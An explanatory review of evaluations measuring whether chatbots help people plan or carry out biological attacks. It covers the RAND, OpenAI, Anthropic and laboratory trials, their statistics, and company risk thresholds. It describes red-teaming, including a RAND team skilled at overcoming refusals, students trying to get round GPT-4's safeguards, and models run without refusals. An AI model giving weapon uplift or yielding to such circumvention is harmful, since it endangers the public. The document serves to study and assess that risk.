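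The testers found that GPT-4 could give general information about how people had pursued such weapons and could criticise a user's plans for acquiring materials. It could also identify genetic changes that affect how harmful a pathogen is. The testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. Many answers were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could delay or sabotage an attacker's work, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough to produce a weapon.

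The card also contains the closest thing to an uplift measurement among these early tests. Testers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and traditional search engines, and found that research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI doesn't report the number of questions or testers, the research times, or the method for judging accuracy. It also doesn't say whether the hours saved were on biology or on one of the other three subjects.

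The testers chose the questions themselves, so they may have favoured ones that suited a chatbot. They were also experts, while OpenAI writes that the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. An expert can save hours with an answer that a novice would misread, but a novice might gain more from a plain explanation. The card doesn't show which effect is larger. OpenAI also cautions that the testers weren't trying to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for a weapon.

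In July 2023, Anthropic reported in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* that it and leading biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months probing its model through a private interface without the monitoring that protects the public version. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, infrequently in most areas but more often in others. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic also reported that changes in training meaningfully reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to extract the long series of correct answers an attacker would need.

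Anthropic withheld almost everything a reader would need to check this, on the grounds that the details were highly sensitive. It says it developed quantitative evaluations but doesn't give the scores, the number of experts who took part, or the areas that worried them. Its chief executive had described the same work to a Senate subcommittee the day before. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) offered senators private briefings and wrote that the officials and researchers his company had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". Without the results, the public can't judge whether that reaction was justified.

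Anthropic made a stronger claim than OpenAI or the MIT researchers. OpenAI had worried about information that is public but hard to find. Amodei told the Senate that some steps towards a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Anthropic wrote in its own account that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks they couldn't otherwise do. It thought both effects were probably small but growing.

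Those are claims about uplift, and Anthropic published no comparison to support them. Further down the same page, it calls measuring the speed-up from a language model compared with a search engine "a very important experiment" to run repeatedly. The experts' view of the baseline, what an attacker could find online, is still an opinion, though it deserves some weight because they may have known this from long experience.

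Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wrote that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years, unless companies added safeguards. That period ended in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted higher danger ratings by then, but a company can raise a rating as a precaution, so the ratings don't settle whether he was right.

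### Why an answer is not a measurement of uplift

Each of these tests included a demonstration that a model would provide some relevant information when asked. Uplift, measured as a difference, is *m* − *b*, where *m* is the share of people who succeed with the model and *b* is the share who succeed with the internet alone. A comparison measures both, but a demonstration gives at best a rough idea of *m*.

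Suppose 80% of testers get a correct answer from a chatbot. The chatbot has lowered their success rate by 20 percentage points if everyone would have found the answer with a search engine, and raised it by 80 points if nobody would have. The demonstration looks the same in both cases, and repeating it with more testers would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

A failed demonstration can be more informative, because uplift can't be larger than *m*. If people who try hard get nothing useful from a model, it adds nothing for people like them on that task. But it's difficult to know whether they tried hard enough. Gopal's participants missed information that the researchers later extracted from the same model, so the model could provide more than the participants found in a few hours.

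Expert testers can find answers that a novice would miss, and a larger sample wouldn't remove this bias. The choice of examples adds another bias. OpenAI says it cherry-picked the examples in its system card to illustrate particular harms, which is sensible when the aim is to find and fix weaknesses.

OpenAI later adopted a design that addressed several of these problems. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with the public model or with a research version that didn't refuse. Comparing the research version with the internet tests the model's knowledge, while comparing it with the public model tests the public model's safeguards. Gopal and colleagues made only the second kind of comparison.

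### The case for acting on a warning

Companies didn't need to wait for trials before acting. Soice and colleagues published because their results concerned them and they wanted others to fix the weakness, and the measures they proposed didn't depend on an exact estimate of uplift. They wanted outside experts to examine new models before release, and developers to leave the most dangerous publications out of training data. By their preliminary estimate, removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They acknowledged that this would make models less useful for research in the affected fields.

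The argument for precaution is that a safeguard is worth having when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that it will prevent a harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. For an epidemic, *H* is enormous, so even a small *p* can justify an inexpensive safeguard. Delay also has drawbacks, because although a company can add a filter to its own service later, it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

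Waiting for data from real attacks would be even worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with computer security, where records of breaches can correct a bad estimate. Successful sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that their base rate is effectively zero, so any baseline is a judgement about what would have happened without AI. According to the paper, nobody has yet published an estimate that covers every stage from idea to attack, states its baseline and has been validated across companies, so anyone who required one in 2023 would still not have it.

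But the baseline matters for precaution too, because *p* is the probability that the safeguard *prevents* the harm. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, a chatbot's refusal would prevent very little. Without that condition, a large enough *H* would justify restricting any source of the information, including libraries. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that much if not all of the information is already available to anyone with above-average search skills, and that skill in handling pathogens is a greater barrier than getting the materials. They worry that attention to AI could distract governments from other biological risks. If they are right, *p* is small, though not necessarily zero.

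Some precautions therefore require less evidence than others. Anthropic's filters and training changes cost relatively little and the company could reverse them, so a worrying demonstration was reason enough to adopt them.

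## Comparing people with and without a chatbot

The first published studies comparing chatbot users with people who had only the internet appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe a RAND study in which teams planned imaginary attacks. In OpenAI's study, individuals answered research questions. Both studies assigned chatbot access at random, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

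These results are evidence about the second step of the five-step argument, that people with a model do better than people with the internet alone. They come from 2023 models, which newer ones have far surpassed, so they don't show what current AI can do. The dispute over how to read them still matters because "no significant difference" is easy to mistake for "no difference", and later trials face the same problem.

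### Fifteen teams at RAND

RAND released its study in two parts, starting with an interim report in October 2023. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* summarises the interim report, saying that the chatbots had written no explicit instructions for making a weapon but had given guidance that could help someone plan an attack. RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter item from the same week, called the replies concerning but added that it "remains to be seen" whether they posed a new level of threat beyond what was already online. At this stage the study, like the other tests of 2023, showed that chatbots would answer questions about planning an attack.

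The final report added the comparison. Forty-five researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, played attackers in 15 teams of three, which Mouton and colleagues call cells. Twelve of these were standard teams. Each was supposed to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience, but not all the members were specialists in bioterrorism.

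The standard teams worked on four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot called LLM A, and one had a different chatbot called LLM B. The report doesn't name the products. Teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. They could use only English-language sources and had to avoid printed material and the dark web.

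Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless), with 7 or more counting as satisfactory. They gave provisional scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements and then scored the plans again. The main measure, viability, combines a plan's biological score *B* with its operational score *O*:

viability = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula penalises plans with uneven scores. A plan that scores 3 and 3 gets a viability of 3, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although both have the same ordinary average.

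| Standard teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| With LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| With LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| With either chatbot (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value of 0.64 means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The team scores in the report imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

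None of the 15 plans was satisfactory. The best plan from a standard team scored 5.11, which is problematic on the grading scale. The graders judged only the plans, and Mouton and colleagues expect that carrying out a plan would be even harder than writing one.

Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operations (p = 0.14) but 0.50 points lower on biology (p = 0.68). If the chatbot helped at all, it seems to have helped with the parts of the plan least related to biology. But each group had only four teams, so one unusual team could change the average a lot. One team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and it got the lowest biology score of the four internet-only teams.

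### Why the chatbots made no visible difference

Mouton and colleagues suggest three reasons why the scores might not differ. The participants may have known too little to imitate real attackers, the set-up may have prevented anyone from producing a good plan, or planning such an attack may simply be very hard. They point out that the first two could produce a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous. They support the third with a terrorism database that lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks over 50 years. That is about 0.02% (the report mistakenly prints 0.0001%), and the median number of deaths was zero.

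The chat logs and interviews suggest more specific reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers and often ask several times. One team with LLM B said it had got the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the 12 standard teams. That is a good reason to distrust tests that rely on users' own impressions of how much a chatbot helped.

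A chatbot can also make people worse at a task. Mouton and colleagues cite a study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which access to a language model improved the quality of work by more than 40% on tasks the model could handle. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. RAND's small negative difference could mean that attack planning was also beyond the model's abilities, but it could also be due to chance.

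Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots. Both had a chatbot, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15. These teams were the closest in the study to novices, the people whom chatbots are thought to make dangerous. But no similar team worked with the internet alone, so we can't tell from their scores whether the chatbot helped or hindered them.

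The third extra team joined later, after others had struggled to get useful help. Its members were skilled at overcoming chatbots' refusals but had no background in biology or operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Based on the logs and interviews, Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of published research rather than to help from the chatbot, which the team used little. The score is also somewhat inflated, because only four experts graded the plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

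Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether the team had access to a chatbot. Large differences between teams also make any small effect of the chatbot very hard to detect.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested more people for much less time. It recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Participants worked under supervision for up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

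Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks covering the stages of an attack from first idea to release. Each concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable plan. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. RAND's description of its grading doesn't mention this precaution.

Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. Only a 10 for accuracy counted as success at a task. OpenAI also scored how innovative the answers were, timed the participants and asked them how difficult they found the tasks.

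| | RAND's standard teams | OpenAI, experts | OpenAI, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chatbot / internet only | 8 teams / 4 teams | 25 people / 25 people | 25 people / 25 people |
| Time allowed | 80 hours each over 7 weeks | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Chatbot | Two unnamed models with safeguards | GPT-4 without refusals | Standard GPT-4 |
| Main result with chatbot | Viability −0.22 (scale of 1 to 9) | Accuracy +0.88, completeness +0.82 (scales of 1 to 10) | Accuracy +0.25, completeness +0.41 (scales of 1 to 10) |
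| Statistically significant | No | No, after correction | No, after correction |
| Laboratory work | None | None | None |

The experts gained more than the students, but they also used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model. Only the experts had a special research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and the students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round the safeguards. OpenAI also warns that its students were older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25, and declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

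OpenAI acknowledges a different weakness in the completeness scores, which may reflect how much people wrote instead of how much they had found out. GPT-4 writes long answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail, consider it important and still not write it down.

In OpenAI's only test for a speed advantage with a comparison group, people with GPT-4 finished no faster than people without it. The *GPT-4 System Card* had reported the year before that the model saved expert testers several hours on some questions. The later result doesn't refute this, because the tasks took only about 20 to 30 minutes each, too short for anyone to save hours.

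Some features of the trial may have hidden a real benefit. GPT-4 had no access to the web or other tools, and a few participants who were given GPT-4 never used it. On the other hand, the participants with GPT-4 were trained to use it well, and a real attacker might not have that training.

Both studies also found that the internet alone was a strong alternative to a chatbot. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants could find with ordinary searches, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold an attacker back than a lack of information. Mouton and colleagues saw no chatbot answer that gave a team critical information it couldn't have found online. This counts against Amodei's claim to the Senate in 2023 that models could already supply some knowledge missing from Google and textbooks, but doesn't disprove it, because Anthropic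 had tested a different model and hasn't published the answers that worried it.

### What a null result can exclude

A trial can only find effects that stand out from the ordinary variation between people. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. With *n* people in each group, the smallest true difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is approximately:

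*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. With 25 people in each group, *d* is 2.8 × 0.283, or about 0.8 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average person with a chatbot ahead of nearly 80% of the people without one.

Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy scores was 1.5 points. A trial of this size could then reliably detect a gain of 1.2 points or more. If the true gain were 0.88 points, as OpenAI observed among experts, the trial would fail to detect it nearly half the time. OpenAI says its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects.

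The smallest difference a trial can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. Halving it therefore takes four times as many people, so a trial would need 100 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and 400 to detect 0.2. Besides adding expense, a larger trial teaches more people something about making biological weapons, which is partly why OpenAI kept its sample small.

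The same problem is worse in RAND's study, which compared teams. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. A difference that size would only just have reached significance, so the study would have missed a true effect of about 1.0 point roughly half the time. The true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger, but an 80% chance of detecting it would take more than thirty times as many teams, or about 400.

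RAND's result makes it very unlikely that the safeguarded chatbots of summer 2023 helped teams like these enough to turn typical bad plans into good ones. The internet-only plans averaged 3.52, so a chatbot would have had to add about 3.5 points to make the average plan satisfactory, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain was 0.8.

Smaller gains remain possible, and so do large gains for a few people. If a chatbot raised one expert in a group of 25 from a score of 4 to a score of 9 and did nothing for the others, the group's average would rise by only 0.2 points. That is too small a change for a trial of this size to detect, but the risk may depend on that one expert. OpenAI therefore also counted the participants who scored at least 8 for accuracy. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

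To show that a chatbot makes no important difference, researchers must decide how large an important difference would be and then show that the whole margin of error falls below it. Neither study set such a threshold. OpenAI says that it doesn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer may change as laboratory services become easier to use. Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

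### The argument over OpenAI's correction

Whether OpenAI's result was null depends on the statistical method. OpenAI tested each of its five measures on each of the five tasks for both groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, about two or three of those comparisons would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. To prevent such false alarms, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it here to 0.1%.

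The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement and so are slightly more sensitive than the two-sided test above. Even so, with a threshold of 0.1% and 25 people in each group, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

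Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, used the footnote to criticize OpenAI's analysis. He argues that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated results without a clear hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and a single test of that question needs no correction. He thinks the company made a worrying result look reassuring, probably by accident. OpenAI's appendix names the statistical tests it used, although Marcus complains that the company didn't specify one.

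Marcus has the better case on the main point. Total accuracy is the natural summary of what the trial was meant to measure, and a correction for 50 tests is a strange choice for a study meant to give early warning. But OpenAI presented accuracy as one of five measures without calling it the main one, so anyone who picks it after seeing the results is choosing a measure that happened to show a significant difference. OpenAI also gives no p-value in the footnote and doesn't say whether the difference was among the experts, the students or everyone together.

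Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this with five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Coin flips are independent, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better researchers, it would tend to lead on every task.

He also points out that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and says that experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed. "Success" here means a score of at least 8, while OpenAI uses the word only for a 10. The numbers are also small, so the estimate is imprecise. The observed rise is 12 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 31. This was also one of five tasks, and corrections for multiple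 tests are meant to discourage picking out a striking result from several.

Marcus doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He calls for a larger group of experts and a single test registered in advance. The single test would remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons and the suspicion that researchers picked a favourable measure.

OpenAI interpreted its results as a sign that the unrestricted GPT-4 "may increase" experts' ability to find information about biological threats, even though none of the differences it tested was statistically significant. This fits the company's view that an early-warning test should above all avoid missing a danger. OpenAI planned to use the data to work out how many participants a later trial would need. The study is best summarized by its estimate that experts with an unrestricted model gained a little under one point on a ten-point scale, with a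 wide margin of error.

### Problems that more participants would not solve

Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks both studies should shape future research instead of settling the question. He argues that both sets of researchers overstated their conclusions. RAND, for instance, wrote in its abstract that language models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, and others later quoted the phrase without mentioning the study's limits. The teams only wrote plans, so the study could measure changes in the plans' quality but not in the risk of an attack. Walsh makes the same objection to OpenAI's phrase "biological threat creation", because its participants looked up information but did not create anything.

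He also complains that the scores leave out useful information. Two of RAND's plans could get the same low mark for completely different reasons, and knowing the reasons would help governments decide what to protect. In OpenAI's scoring, someone who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps. The rule makes sense for judging whether an attempt would succeed, but it is less useful for finding out what a chatbot helps with, because a person who gets most of a task right may score no better than one who gets nothing right.

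Walsh also doubts that the results apply more widely. RAND didn't name its chatbots, so nobody can repeat the test with the same ones or work out which features of a model matter. He mistakenly says that OpenAI used only one threat scenario, when the company describes five tasks about five different agents. Five short tasks with fixed answers are still a narrow sample, and he is right that RAND's open-ended scenarios gave people more of the freedom a real attacker would have.

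A company that studies its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, as Walsh notes, but independent researchers don't automatically get access to unreleased or modified models. For its study, OpenAI could give its experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, while the RAND teams had to work with whatever answers the safeguards allowed. If a model keeps refusing, a null result may show only that the refusals worked.

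The RAND and OpenAI studies were not fully independent. Gryphon Scientific supplied 18 of RAND's 45 attackers and two of its eight graders. For OpenAI's study, it wrote the tasks and scoring rules and provided the graders. If Gryphon's specialists misjudged what makes an attack plan good, both studies would share the error.

OpenAI suggests several reasons why it saw a possible gain and RAND didn't, including its unrestricted model, larger sample, shorter tasks and use of individuals instead of teams. These may all matter, but the results don't conflict, because RAND's margin of error includes a modest benefit and OpenAI's includes a very small one. Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on AI and biological risk at the end of 2024 and judged the existing studies to be at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency.

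By then the models in both studies were already out of date. Mouton and colleagues had warned that they couldn't tell whether attack planning was just beyond the chatbots' abilities or far beyond them, so their result gave no indication of how long it would hold. RAND itself soon published a very different view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that newer models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their paper and the null result of 2024 can't refute each other because they concern different models, and the 2025 paper also includes no controlled comparison.

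## Company thresholds and laboratory trials

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a planning trial with Claude Opus 4. Participants with the model scored 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, and the company tightened its safeguards partly because of this result. OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Both companies called these steps precautionary because neither had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model's help. In February 2026, researchers published a large laboratory trial in which about as many novices completed the main tasks with a chatbot as without one.

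### Acting without proof

Anthropic pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch of Claude Opus 4 the first real test of that policy. The threshold at issue was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic defines in the model's system card as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company measures that help against the tools available in 2023, rather than only against the previous model, so that small increases from one model to the next don't add up unnoticed.

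Anthropic uses two kinds of test. A low score on a "rule-out" test is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. A "rule-in" test, which is harder to run because it typically needs human volunteers, has a higher bar, and a model that clears it probably has the ability. A model can therefore score too high for the company to rule the danger out and too low to confirm it. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 was in this intermediate range and applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

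A rating reached in this way is a decision about which mistake the company would rather make. It isn't an estimate of the probability of an attack, which would also depend on how many people want to carry one out and whether they could get the materials and avoid discovery. Anthropic writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test carries over to the real world and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

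### Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, along with its research tools. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
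|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached a ratio of 1.53 in the previous round of testing, after Deloitte updated its rubric.

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 for the company to rule out ASL-3.

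That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Anthropic doesn't define the ± figures beside the scores. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If they are margins of error for the averages, the interval is wider. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the 2.8 threshold.

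The upper level is harder to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and used this trial as an example of unclear reporting. The upper level is five times the internet group's score of 25%, or 125%, which is possible only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic doesn't give the range. It also doesn't explain where the two levels came from or publish the rubric. Ho and Berg accept that a rubric might contain dangerous information, but the maximum score presumably doesn't.

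Anthropic also offers an alternative to the fivefold level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean

raw uplift = (score with model − score without) / score with model

which gives about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4. On this formula, 0.8 is simply the fivefold level again. If raw uplift instead means the plain difference between the scores, the group with the model would have needed 105%. So if 100% was the maximum, no result could have reached the level of significant risk once the internet group had averaged 25%. The trial could fail to rule out the danger, but it couldn't confirm it.

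The scores are also averages for partly correct plans, and every participant made at least one critical error. If success means a plan without such an error, nobody succeeded in either condition. Anthropic later wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that plans made with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the others. Having fewer critical failures brings a plan closer to working, although one is enough to make it fail.

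In the same post, Anthropic calls its results an important update to RAND's null result, which came from a similar design. Anthropic's participants used a much newer model without safeguards, while RAND's teams used chatbots that refused many questions. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from the missing safeguards rather than the newer model.

Other tests also influenced the decision, with mixed results. Specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially increased risk in certain steps toward a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model also did two long virology tasks without a human partner. Its best score in five attempts at one was 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as evidence for ASL-3, and it scored 0.72 on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological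 weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

Ho and Berg conclude that company tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests leave the danger plausible and better tests would be hard to run. They also point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a higher risk rating brings extra safety work. The Future of Life Institute's table *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covers seven AI companies and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one with GPT-4.

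### OpenAI's "High" rating

In July 2025, OpenAI gave a precautionary "High" rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is its threshold for the rating.

OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT agent was slightly better. It reasoned that enough improvements would bring a model to High, even if each one might look minor, and it didn't want to wait until it was sure. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such safeguards.

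None of the biological tests in OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent compared how people performed with and without the model. In one test, OpenAI asked models to fix errors in published laboratory procedures and compared their scores with those of 19 scientists who had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median scientist, who scored 42%. On a multiple-choice test about unwritten know-how, every model OpenAI tested scored above the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

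OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

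This evidence is informed opinion about uplift, which is weaker than a measurement. It was good enough to support OpenAI's rating, which meant that the company would add safeguards while the question of uplift was open. OpenAI did not claim to have measured uplift.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Both companies also used the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in spring 2025 by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. The questions, many of which include images, describe a problem in a virology experiment and ask what to do about it. SecureBio wrote them to be hard to answer by searching the internet and to draw on knowledge people usually pick up in a laboratory.

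In the standard version, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and a person or model gets credit only for identifying every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

For the comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions they hadn't seen before from their own sub-fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used the same kind of expert baseline, reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them.

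The result is impressive because the experts were answering questions in their own fields. It also depends on the test conditions, since a virologist with a failed experiment normally has days to think, can ask colleagues, and can try out fixes. The low average also reflects strict marking, because an answer with one mistake scores the same as a blank one. OpenAI's card gives an average human score of 40% on 350 SecureBio questions, which it describes as multiple-choice, so a different format may explain the gap between the two figures.

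Anthropic described the test as "saturated", meaning too easy to show differences between new models, because its models had passed the human average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was still less than half the maximum. They consider the test much more informative about biological risk than the other common benchmarks. They still hesitate to infer uplift from it, because a high score on such a test is ambiguous, although a low one is reassuring.

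With its safeguards removed and web browsing enabled, ChatGPT agent scored no higher on the test than OpenAI's earlier models, so the test was not the reason it crossed OpenAI's threshold. SecureBio also manually tested the agent on 15 questions that o3 usually got wrong, and it failed those too.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The third step of the five-step argument is that the advantage a chatbot gives its users persists in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this step so far. One of the paper's two senior authors is Luca Righetti, whose model of bioterrorism assumes large gains from an AI coach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

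The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. All had four hours of training in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

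Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to work out the procedure and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a chatbot.

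The main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial began, was whether participants completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people finished, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group. If one more person in the chatbot group had finished, the two rates would have been practically identical, and with two more the chatbot group's rate would have been higher. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a chatbot to 6 points better. The chatbot group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

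Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet and 40.4% with a chatbot. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Four people in the chatbot group finished, whereas a 27% success rate would have meant about 21.

That is strong evidence against the predictions but weak evidence about uplift. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The null result therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely for novices like these in the time they had, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

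Other results from the trial favour the chatbots. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people in the chatbot group succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group (55.3%). This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding in the chatbot group and 40 of 64 in the internet group. This comparison is less trustworthy because it excludes people who dropped out, and the chatbot may have affected who stayed. The chatbot group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

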